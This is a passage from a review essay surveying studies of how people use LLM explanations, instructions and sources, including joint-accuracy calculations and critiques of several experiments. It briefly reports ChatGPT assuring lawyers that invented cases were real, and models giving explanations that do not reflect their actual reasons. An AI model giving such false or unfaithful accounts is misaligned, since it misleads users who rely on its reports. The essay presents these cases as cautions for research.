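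| Arguments shown | Social: right answer | Social: wrong answer | Gap | General: right answer | General: wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Arguments in favour of an answer made it seem more likely if it was wrong, but less likely if it was right. Palta and colleagues suggest that when readers see an argument for something obvious, they start to wonder whether it is obvious. Every kind of argument also narrowed the gap between how likely right and wrong answers seemed, which is more worrying for anyone who has to decide.

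These results should be read with caution because, for arguments in favour on the social questions, the overall change in ratings fell just short of significance (p = 0.069). People also rated one answer at a time rather than choosing between answers, and on average they still rated the right answers higher. But GPT-4o wrote arguments for both sides on request, so at least one argument in each pair could not have reflected the answer it would have given itself, and the arguments still changed people's ratings.

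In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) did have people make decisions. Their 320 participants each judged 20 cases, either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. One group saw nothing else, while three other groups also read an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive, depending on the group.

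GPT-4o's explanations made no significant difference to people's accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did change how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03). The clearest increase came from the neutral explanations, and the extremely persuasive ones may have discouraged people from following it. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra agreement came on cases where the prediction was wrong. That would explain how people could follow a mostly correct model more often without getting more answers right.

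These explanations, too, could only rearrange facts the participant already had. The experiment did not measure whether the explanations were faithful, so it doesn't show whether faithful ones would have worked better.

### When unfaithfulness matters

A model's explanations can be useful even though it can't report its reasons. Sarkar points out that when someone asks an AI system for a spreadsheet formula, explaining what the formula does matters far more than explaining how the model came up with it. The school method for adding 36 and 59 is useful for the same reason.

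Karvonen and colleagues found that Google's Gemma-3-27B, when explaining a short program, described one function as returning numbers from 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts, when it actually returned 2 to 11. After they renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused it. The cause is interesting to a researcher, but a programmer who only wants to know what the function returns can work through the arithmetic, or run the function a few dozen times, without learning why the model went wrong.

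An unfaithful explanation does little harm when readers can both check the reasons themselves and establish the answer from them. Readers may be able to check that a student has missed only two classes and wants to go to university, but these facts don't show that the student will pass. Readers still have to decide how far to trust the model's judgement, and knowing what it was based on helps them do that.

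Suppose a model advises 100 tenants. In 80 cases its advice depends on the facts and is right 90% of the time. In the other 20 it repeats whatever the tenant already suspected and is right half the time. That makes 82 correct answers. A free legal clinic can review 20 of the cases and always gets them right. If the explanations are faithful, the tenants can see which 20 answers only repeat their suspicions and send those to the clinic, so 92 tenants end up with the right answer. If all 100 explanations give equally plausible legal reasons, the model's advice is just as accurate, but the tenants can't tell which answers to doubt. They can only pick 20 cases at random, and about 86 end up with the right answer.

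Faithfulness matters even more to someone who has to approve a model for many future decisions. An official who read GPT-5.2's principle about not taking active measures would expect the model to treat men and women alike. Researchers make a similar assumption. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers base their method or a safety claim on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's reasoning. Of 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

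Sarkar proposes that the model state that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer to make the user think. Results from Palta and colleagues suggest that this has a drawback. People who read arguments on both sides rated right answers 0.65 to 0.75 points lower than people who read none, while their ratings of wrong answers barely changed. However, people could already answer those questions, and arguments on both sides might help more when the user starts out with no idea of the answer.

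Sarkar uses the case of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented as a cautionary example. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said that it was and that they would find it in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The lawyers would have avoided the mistake if they had been given a faithful account of where the citation came from, or if they had looked the case up in either database.

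## Explaining how to do something to a person who knows less

Instructions that work for one person can fail for another who knows less. If a plumber says over the phone, "Turn off the stopcock before you change the washer", a customer who has done it before needs nothing more. Someone who has never heard of a stopcock needs to know what it is (the valve that shuts off the water) and where to look for it.

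Common ground is what two people both know and know that they share. If a plumber isn't sure that a customer knows what a stopcock is, the plumber still has to explain or ask, even if the customer does know. If the plumber wrongly assumes that the customer knows, the customer can't follow the instruction, and the plumber may not find out until the kitchen floods.

People build common ground as they talk. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews experiments on this going back to the 1960s. In early experiments, people described unfamiliar patterns to a partner over the telephone, and their descriptions got shorter as each pair settled on names for the patterns. Krauss and Fussell later found that speakers overestimate how much their listeners know. In conversation this does limited harm, because the listener can ask, look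 puzzled or do the wrong thing, and the speaker can try again. Clark and Brennan, who set out the theory in 1991, pointed out that starting with a rough description and repairing it often takes the two people less effort than working out a perfect one in advance.

Someone writing instructions gets no such feedback and has to guess what the reader knows and where they will go wrong.

### Directions to a hidden treasure

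Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, studied one-way instructions. They showed 50 people complete maps of 24 small dungeons on a computer. For each map, people wrote a message to guide a partner to a hidden treasure, knowing that the partner would see only the area around their current position. The 1,200 messages averaged 21 words.

The researchers then used a simulated follower to score the messages. An LLM, a version of DeepSeek R1, first translated each message into a small program with two parts. One part, the policy, specified which moves to make in which situations. The other, the value map, marked which places were worth heading for. The follower used this program to choose its moves while observing only its surroundings. If the program turned out to be unusable, for instance because the follower kept running into dead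 ends, the LLM translated the message again. Each message got several attempts, and its score was:

*utility = −α × replanning − β × shortest path + γ × success*

Replanning is the average number of times per attempt that the follower had to return to the LLM. The shortest path is the number of steps in the best successful attempt, or the maximum number allowed if every attempt failed. Success is the share of attempts that reached the treasure. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each part counts.

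Suppose the weights are 1 for replans, 0.1 for steps and 10 for the success rate. One message leads the follower to the treasure in all four attempts, with a shortest path of 20 steps and one replan per attempt. Its utility is −1 − 2 + 10 = 7. Another message leads the follower to the treasure in only one of four attempts, takes 30 steps and needs three replans per attempt, so its utility is −3 − 3 + 2.5 = −3.5.

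Zhou and colleagues assume that people tend to choose messages with high utility, but don't always choose the best one. In their model, the probability of choosing a message is proportional to exp(λ × utility), so a writer with a larger λ chooses better messages more reliably. With λ = 0.1, someone choosing between the two messages above would pick the first nearly three times as often as the second.

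Zhou and colleagues give three messages for one map that show what makes a message score well. The low-scoring message, "Proceed as best you can to the top right of the map," is accurate but doesn't help a follower choose between two corridors. The middle one was a list of key presses, three to the left, three up and so on. It works if the follower counts correctly, but after one miscount every later instruction is wrong, and the follower has no way of noticing. The high-scoring message began "Go left until you hit a wood box" and continued from one wall or box to the next. The follower will see each of these landmarks and so know when to turn and whether the last step was correct.

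Three further experiments, all preregistered like the first, tested whether the scores predicted how people rated the messages and how well they searched with them. In one, 50 people rated three messages for each map, classified by score as good, medium and bad. Each higher level of quality raised the rating by about 18 points out of 100. In another, 50 people looked for the treasure without any message. In the last, 150 people looked for it with one good, medium or bad message per map, and each person received a mix of the three. People with a message took about eight fewer steps than people without one, and each higher level of quality reduced the path by nearly four more. The comparison between good and bad messages is more reliable than the comparison with no message, because the same people received both good and bad messages, while the people without messages took part in a separate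 experiment.

Once the researchers accounted for the utility score, a message's length barely helped predict how people would rate it. Its content mattered more. People needed 25 steps on average when the message included actions to take, and 34 when it didn't. They rated messages that only described the goal at 25 points, those with only actions at 62, and those with both at 64. The last two scored about the same overall, but messages with both did better on hard maps.

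The writers seem to have understood some of this. They wrote more for maps with many corridors and dead ends, where a wrong turn is hard to recover from, but no more for maps where the treasure was further away. It seems sensible for instructions in general to put the detail where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

The simulated follower was an imperfect stand-in for a person. People gave high ratings to 15 messages that the follower did poorly with. These averaged 35 words, and 60% of them included the number of steps to take. Another 19 messages, averaging 17 words, worked well for the follower but got lower ratings. People may be able to cope with long directions that confuse an LLM, or they may just like the look of thorough directions, as people in the food experiment liked the ingredient lists that made them worse at catching mistakes. The comparison used ratings rather than paths,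 so it can't show which explanation is right.

People wrote all of these messages, and the LLM only interpreted them. The experiments therefore provide a lot of evidence about what makes directions useful, but none about whether LLMs can write them.

### The same request with and without labels

*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) did test messages written by LLMs. In its online game, a robot with a problem asks a bystander for help. The bystander has to drive the robot somewhere, connect two of its parts, fetch an object, or find the robot and then repair it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each wrote one request for each of eight scenes, and 70 people tried to act on them. Half of these people, the "experts", saw reference information such as the names of parts and rooms, while the "novices" did the same tasks without it.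 "Expert" here therefore means someone with more information on the screen, not someone with more skill.

With the LLMs' requests, the experts completed 73.9% of their trials (207 of 280) and the novices completed 57.5% (161 of 280), a gap of 16.4 percentage points. The gap was almost the same, at 16.8 points, in an earlier part of the project when people wrote the requests.

The requests people wrote help explain the gap. In the repair task, only the experts could see the parts' invented names, such as "Vornak".

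| What the request contained | Requests | Experts who succeeded | Novices who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of parts only | 19 | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and visible features, such as colour or shape | 43 | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Visible features only | 43 | 85.7% | 68.8% |

The writers were told in the game which information their reader might lack, but some still used only names. The researchers didn't assign writers to a kind of request, so those who described the parts may also have been more careful in other ways. Even so, a novice could probably pick out an unlabelled Vornak only by trial and error.

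Ekpo and colleagues suggest that a request should focus on what the reader can't find out while doing the task. In the fetching task, novices could learn a room's name by walking into it. When people wrote the requests, the experts' advantage in this task was small enough to be due to chance. But when LLMs wrote them, the gap was the largest of all, 62.9% for experts against 41.4% for novices. Being able to look for information doesn't guarantee that people find it in time.

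In all four tasks, novices did better with requests written by LLMs than with those written by people. In the repair task, about 63% succeeded, compared with 46%. The researchers collected the two sets of results separately and from different samples, so this doesn't establish that LLMs write better requests. The LLMs also had a disadvantage they wouldn't have in a conversation, because each had to write a single request for both groups and the readers couldn't ask questions. A model told that its reader had no labels might close more of the gap.

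Closing the gap is not always an improvement, though. Ekpo and colleagues tried two automatic methods of choosing among the requests that people had written. The first chose requests with which 87.5% of experts and 25% of novices succeeded. With the second method's choices, 62.5% of both groups succeeded. The second method is better if experts and novices are equally common, but on these figures the first is better as soon as more than 60% of readers are experts. (Each method chose only eight requests, so the percentages are rough.)

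### Knowing what people find hard

To write for a novice, a model has to anticipate where the novice will get stuck. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the related ability to tell which exam questions people find hard. They used about 4,200 questions from the US medical licensing exam, the SAT and Cambridge English reading tests, with difficulty levels based on how real students had done. They gave 21 models the questions with their correct answers and asked each model to estimate how hard the questions were.

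The researchers compared the models' ranking of the questions by difficulty with the students'. On their scale, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models averaged 0.28 across the exams, and only 0.13 on the medical one. GPT-4.1 scored highest overall, at 0.44. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than GPT-4.1 but scored only 0.34 at judging their difficulty, so being better at solving problems evidently doesn't make a model better at recognizing what others find hard.

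Li and colleagues attribute this to the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by over 90% of the models. The models also couldn't pretend to know less. When asked to answer as a weak student would, their accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. Averaging a model's difficulty estimates over several student roles helped, raising GPT-5's score from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues think this helped because random errors cancelled out, not because the model successfully imagined the students.

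These models are more than a year old, and the study has no comparison with teachers, who might not score much above 0.44 either. Ranking whole exam questions is also different from noticing that a reader won't know a particular word. The LLMs in the robot game must often have noticed this, or fewer novices would have found the right parts. Still, an LLM has no reason to add a sentence explaining a step it rates as easy.

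### When the user has to explain

In many conversations with an LLM, the user knows more than the model, at least about what they want. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation*, Virdi and Pu (2026) tested how well people communicate this. They showed six people simple web pages made of empty boxes. Each person described a page to Claude Opus 4.8, looked at what it built, and sent corrections until they were satisfied or ran out of time. In another version, an LLM gave the instructions instead of a person.

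Virdi and Pu scored the finished pages with a formula based on 718 judgements by 19 other people, who each time chose which of two pages was closer to the original. A perfect copy scores 1. Pages built from people's instructions scored 0.749 on average, while those built from Claude Opus 5's instructions scored about 0.93.

People were almost as good as the LLMs at explaining which box went where, but they did worse on the boxes' proportions. An LLM can give a box's width as a number, but most people would write something like "a bit wider", which leaves the builder to guess how much. More than half of people's messages only adjusted what was already there, and those messages produced just 8.5% of their total improvement.

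The LLMs also worked differently from people. Claude Opus 5 described the whole page in its first message and averaged over 700 characters per message, while people built the page up gradually and averaged 214. This difference doesn't explain the gap. When Virdi and Pu limited Claude to mentioning four boxes per message, it needed more messages but still finished at about 0.93.

Six people are far too few for a firm conclusion. The formula is also based on pages made from people's instructions, so it may be inaccurate for the proportions of pages made from an LLM's instructions. Some of those pages were closer to the original than any the formula is based on. Outside an experiment, people rarely have an exact design to copy, and someone who just wants a decent web page may not care that a box is slightly too narrow.

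Some people are much better than others at working with a model. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI help. On average, GPT-4o improved people's performance by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B improved it by 23. Riedl and Weidmann also estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and with AI, adjusting for problem difficulty, and found that the two abilities were distinct. People who were good at working out what others know and think, a skill psychologists call theory of mind, did better with AI but no better alone.

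*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points to evidence against the idea that people who did well with AI just handed the problem over and copied the answer. People who did especially well with AI on problems it could solve by itself also tended to do especially well on problems it couldn't (a correlation of 0.80), where copying would not have helped. The paper also reports that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero got no benefit from AI. That is less convincing because the estimated effect of −0.07 has an uncertainty range of −0.84 to 0.70, so AI could have helped or harmed them.

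Riedl and Weidmann couldn't assign people a theory of mind, so some other trait, such as writing carefully, might explain why people did well on both measures. But Riedl and Weidmann also found that each person's perspective-taking varied from moment to moment and that the quality of the AI's responses rose and fell with it, which a fixed trait can't explain.

Perspective-taking also has limits. When undergraduates described a legal case to an assistant, the law students included more of the key details because they knew which ones mattered. A tenant who doesn't know that a cleaning clause is important won't mention it, however good they are at imagining what information the model needs.

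### Asking and checking

The model can recognize that the clause is important, so it can ask about it. In the tests with Chinese court cases, models did worse when facts were missing, and asking questions recovered part of that loss. A model can also ask what the user meant or whether the user has understood.

Poelitz and colleagues tested how well this works in a two-player puzzle. The helper sees a pattern of four pieces, and the worker has to build it from the helper's messages, choosing from 24 pieces, many of them similar. Forty people played with GPT-4.1, half as the helper and half as the worker. In half of the pairs, the helper could also see what the worker had built so far.

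When two people do tasks like this and the helper can't see the work, they compensate by describing things in greater detail, confirming more and asking more questions. In this study, which paired a person with a model, the pairs made more mistakes when the helper couldn't see the work, yet they asked fewer questions and made fewer corrections. In one game, a person asked the model whether a piece was in the right place. The model answered that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece instead of asking the person to describe what was there. In another, a person told the model to rotate a piece and had to give the same correction again in the next puzzle. Over four puzzles with the same pieces, the pairs did not get significantly better.

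People did most of the adapting. The model sometimes referred to pieces by identification numbers, and some people used them too ("put ID0 on 0,0"), although they then had to remember or look up which piece was which. People soon shortened their own descriptions to "the spiral" or "the checkerboard", but the model kept repeating its full ones. Each combination of role and view had only ten people, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so these results may not hold for current models.

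Professionals describe the same imbalance. In *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and others who work on products with LLMs. The researchers reported that the user usually has to notice a misunderstanding, find its cause and steer the model back. Some teams have the model restate its assumptions so they can check them. That could help the tenant, who might not think to mention a cleaning clause but would probably react to "I'm assuming your contract says nothing about cleaning." The interviews can't show how much this helps, and a user in a hurry could easily approve a wrong assumption.

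### Guiding someone through a task

In a longer task, common ground keeps changing because each action changes what there is to know. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants that see what the user sees and tell them what to do next, as an assistant on smart glasses might. Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated the user by reading the assistant's guidance and choosing actions, such as opening a fridge or picking up a cup, for a figure in a three-dimensional virtual world. The researchers told it to follow the guidance rather than any intentions of its own.

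There were 120 tasks. In one, a new laboratory worker has to clear up broken glass and put away 14 bottles of chemicals according to the safety rules. A task counts as completed only if everything ends up as it should. The best of 12 models, Claude Fable 5.1, got the simulated person through 41.7% of the tasks. It did well on tasks that came down to a decision, such as which supplier was cheaper, and completed 85% of them. On tasks that required step-by-step guidance, it completed 20%. With ideal guidance, the same simulated person completed every task, so the failures were the assistants' fault. (The all-or-nothing scoring makes them look worse than they were, since on average Fable 5.1 achieved about a third of the required results in the guidance tasks.)

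In 70% to 86% of failed tasks, depending on the model, the assistant's first error was misreading the scene or forgetting something. In 13.6% of Fable 5.1's failures, the first error was failing to turn the goal into guidance the person could follow.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless call communication critical. They point out that GLM 5.3 Flash scored about the same as Fable 5.1 on average across nine abilities, but scored ten points lower on communication and completed 30% of the tasks. This compares only two models, and Claude Opus 5 doesn't fit the pattern. It scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1 on communication and still completed only 33.3%. For clear instructions to be of much use, the assistant also has to keep track of where the bottles are.

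The assistants did ask for information they lacked, without being specifically told to. They asked the simulated person to look around the room, or to turn a package over so that they could read the label. GPT-4.1 might have avoided some of its mistakes in the puzzle by asking for the information it lacked.

A real person might do worse than the simulated one, because people mishear, lose patience and ignore good advice, as some of the clinicians in Nairobi did. Patience would matter because Fable 5.1 led the simulated person through nearly seven times as many actions as necessary in the tasks for blind users that it completed. But a real person might also do better, because the simulated one completed no tasks without an assistant, whereas a real laboratory worker would put many of the bottles in the right place unaided and might object when told to put one in the wrong place.

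## Knowing when to follow the model and when to overrule it

Appropriate reliance means following a model's answers when they are right and overruling them when they are wrong. Overreliance is following a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. A laboratory worker who makes either mistake with an instruction may cause an accident.

Nobody can always follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, because people who already knew whether the answer was right wouldn't need the model. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, therefore find it unfair to define appropriate reliance this way. Suppose a model is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time. It is sensible for the person to accept the model's answer when unsure, but under the usual definition this is a mistake whenever the answer is wrong. Fok and Weld would rather call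 reliance appropriate when people follow the model in cases where they can expect it to do better than they would. That is a fairer way to judge someone's strategy. In an experiment, though, the researchers know the right answers, and they can use the usual definition to see which kind of mistake does more harm.

### Joint accuracy

Suppose a model is right in a share *p* of cases. When it is right, people end with its answer at a rate *A*, the agreement rate. When it is wrong, they still reach the right answer at a rate *R*, their error recovery. So they get *pA* of all cases right with the model's answer and (1 − *p*)*R* right in spite of it. No case belongs to both groups, so joint accuracy is the sum:

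*joint accuracy = pA + (1 − p)R*

Of the 100 tenants with a dispute over a deposit, 75 got the right advice and 55 of those acted on it, so *p* is 0.75 and the agreement rate *A* is 55 ÷ 75, or about 73%. Suppose the ten others who made the right decision had all received bad advice. Then error recovery *R* is 10 ÷ 25, or 40%, and the formula gives 0.75 × 0.733 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.65, matching the 65 right decisions. Raising *A* by ten percentage points would raise joint accuracy by 7.5 points. The same rise in *R* would add only 2.5 points, because the model is wrong less often than it is right.

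A person who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine an AI system that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 10% of the time. Two people, Avery and Blake, can always tell when it is right, and otherwise classify the image themselves. Avery does this correctly 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Both follow the system exactly when it is right, but Avery gets 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the images right, while Blake gets 55%.

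### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on when people follow an AI system. In two of them, people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing pattern in a three-by-three grid from eight options. In the third, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the picture most influenced the AI's answer. People were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose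 to 3.81 after the explanation. So people became more confident after the explanation without becoming more accurate. But these averages combine texts and heatmaps, and the explanation always came last, so part of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time.

People were more willing to follow the AI when they were unsure. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched 82% of the time if they had rated their confidence 1, and 36% of the time if they had rated it 5. This is reasonable as long as their confidence is justified.

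The second experiment had 100 participants in five groups of 20. Everyone solved ten puzzles, and four of the groups had help from an AI that was right on six of them. People without AI got 24.6% right. The AI's answer alone raised this to 53.5%, the answer with a heatmap to 55.0%, and the answer with an LLM explanation to 57.0%. People who saw the probability the AI gave to each option did best, at 60.5%, about the same as the AI's own 60%.

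The third experiment had four groups of 20, each with ten law-school questions. The AI was again right on six of them. Here the LLM explanations were clearly the most helpful.

| Task and help | Agreement rate | Error recovery | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer and LLM explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
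| Law questions: answer and LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law questions: answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law questions: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The formula reproduces these results. For the law questions with LLM explanations, it gives 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725. Of the 24-point improvement over the bare answer, 16 points came from people accepting more of the right answers and eight from their recovering from more of the wrong ones. They still failed to recover from more than half of the model's errors. Their accuracy was higher than the model's own 60%, but the experiment can't show how much the model helped because no group answered the law questions without AI.

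In the puzzles, people shown LLM explanations recovered from 13 of a possible 80 errors, and people shown probabilities recovered from 30. Each group had 20 people, with four wrong answers per person. A test of the recovery rates across the groups gives p = 0.055, just short of significance. (The paper also gives a p-value below 0.001 for recovery, but with the same test statistic as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error. The law questions have the same problem.) The abstract's claim that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from errors is therefore too strong. The subtitle, *When LLM Explanations Fail to Improve Human-AI Team Performance*, fits the puzzles but not the law questions.

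Cohen and colleagues also conclude that people's ratings are a poor guide to how well they perform. That was true of confidence in the first experiment. In the other two, however, people gave the highest ratings for clarity and trust to the help that led to the most correct answers, which was probabilities for the puzzles and LLM explanations for the law questions.

The researchers also calculated what would happen if the AI decided the easy puzzles by itself. They used the AI's answer whenever its top option led the next by more than ten percentage points, and the person's answer otherwise. This would have got 69.5% right, more than any of the groups. But nobody used such a system. The figure comes from the answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities, and people might think less or more carefully about a puzzle if they knew the AI had left it to them.

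### Can the reader verify the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer, which may be why explanations help with some tasks and not others.

Their main example is a maze. Finding out whether there is a way through can take a long time, but if an AI system highlights a path, anyone can trace it in seconds. If the path goes through a wall, the person knows not to rely on it and can search the maze without help. Such a person can do better than the AI, even if the AI is often wrong. By contrast, a judge can confirm every fact behind a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and still not know whether the prediction is right.

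Whether an explanation is useful depends on the exact question. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI has to say which is nearest. A path to one exit proves little, because another exit might be closer. If the AI gave the shortest path to each exit, the reader could compare them.

To support the thesis, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people working with the AI did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score.

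This pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations people could verify, presumably knowing how each study had turned out. One of their five successes is also doubtful. In that study, Bowman and colleagues had people question an LLM about difficult problems, and the people and the model did better together than either did alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That is a good strategy, but it doesn't involve verifying anything.

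The thesis seems to fit the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, but it predicts a difference between their two tasks only if explanations are harder to check in one of them, and nobody measured that. People can check explanations in both tasks. For a law-school question, a reader can compare the explanation with the short passage it refers to. For a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn sentences back into shapes and positions, which Cohen and colleagues believe overloads working memory. But if an explanation says that each row has one more triangle than the row above, anyone can look at the grid and count.

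Fok and Weld also list written explanations of LSAT questions among those that people can't verify. They based this on *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), in which Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people 20 LSAT questions, with about 100 people in each group. People who saw an expert's explanation along with the AI's answer and confidence did no better than those who saw only the answer and confidence. Cohen and colleagues reused these expert explanations, and people who read them got only 55.5% right. So either people can verify explanations of LSAT questions after all, or something else made the LLM's explanations better than the experts'.

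One possible reason for the result is how many answer options the explanations covered. Cohen and colleagues prompted ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on every answer choice and how it related to the argument. Each expert text argued for a single option, and Bansal's team had written the supporting arguments for the wrong ones. Comments on all four answers would help a reader compare them and choose the best. If that explains the result, the thesis would still hold, but the result would have little to do with whether an LLM or an expert wrote the text.

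The two tasks also used different models to write the explanations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles and the newer ChatGPT-5 explained the law questions, so the law explanations may have been better. In the puzzle task, the groups did not all have the same AI or the same puzzles. The probabilities came from a neural network built for this kind of puzzle, and the researchers chose ten puzzles for each group so that its AI would be right on exactly six. People who read explanations may have recovered less often because the puzzles Claude got wrong were also harder for people. A better test of the thesis would keep the model and questions the same and vary only how easily readers can check the explanation.

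### Sources and contradictions

If the thesis is right, giving people something to check the answer against should help more than giving them a longer argument. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. In the study, 308 people each answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. With each question, people saw a prepared response from an LLM named Theta, which was wrong half the time. The response could include an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

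| Response | Agreement rate | Error recovery | Joint accuracy, model right 50% of the time | Joint accuracy if the model were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow it when it was right and less likely when it was wrong, which is what appropriate reliance requires. The last two columns are calculated from these rates using the formula. In the experiment, sources without an explanation gave the best overall result. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, an explanation with sources would be best, since accepting right answers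 would matter more. But people might well behave differently with a better model.

Adding sources to a response that gave only an answer made people take about 11 seconds longer when the answer was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. The extra time on wrong answers suggests that some people noticed a conflict and tried to resolve it. People also found sources less satisfying than an explanation. When the answer was right, they rated how well the response justified it at 4.45 out of 7 with only sources and 5.52 with only an explanation.

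Most people (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so opening one may not explain the whole difference. And 37% is low, considering that the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. People can fail to find the one sentence on a long web page that settles a question.

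Some participants said that sources made an answer more credible just by being there. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that irrelevant or broken links could make a bad answer look trustworthy.

People check much more when the evidence is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two short documents right beside the AI's verdict on a claim, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Of 208 people, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. They used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to these rates, but people checked less when they had one. Only 55% to 57% of them opened every document, compared with 83% of those without an explanation.

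The experiment had no group without documents, so it can't show how much the documents improved decisions. People also chose between using the verdict and doing more research, which is easier than finding the right answer. Checking was also slow. The session averaged half an hour for eight claims and a questionnaire, whereas people in the experiment with Theta spent about a minute on each question.

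Better tools could make AI answers easier to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers about documents. They worked faster with either the relevant passages or an LLM's explanation than with the document alone, and were no less accurate. But they relied on the AI more when shown the explanation and less when shown the passages. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes directly measuring whether a justification helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones, and finds that adding suitable outside information makes justifications better at this.

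Looking things up carefully can still mislead people. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4 and could search online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

People can sometimes catch an error without looking anything up, because the explanation contradicts itself. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes it roughly half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations had a contradiction like this. Discouragingly, people still agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the ones with consistent explanations. The difference comes from only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. Kim and colleagues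 suggest software that finds and highlights contradictions, which would spare readers some of the work.

How an explanation presents its reasoning also affects what people notice. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and planted one error in some of the texts. People preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they found errors better in plain step-by-step reasoning. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms, where people reported errors in correct reasoning. False alarms matter too, because a person who wrongly rejects a right answer lowers the agreement rate.

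Reasoning can also look fine but lead to a wrong result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewed the work of AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Six participants accepted wrong outcomes because the process seemed reasonable. Following an agent's steps only helps people who can tell when a step is missing or its result is wrong.

### Arguments for both answers

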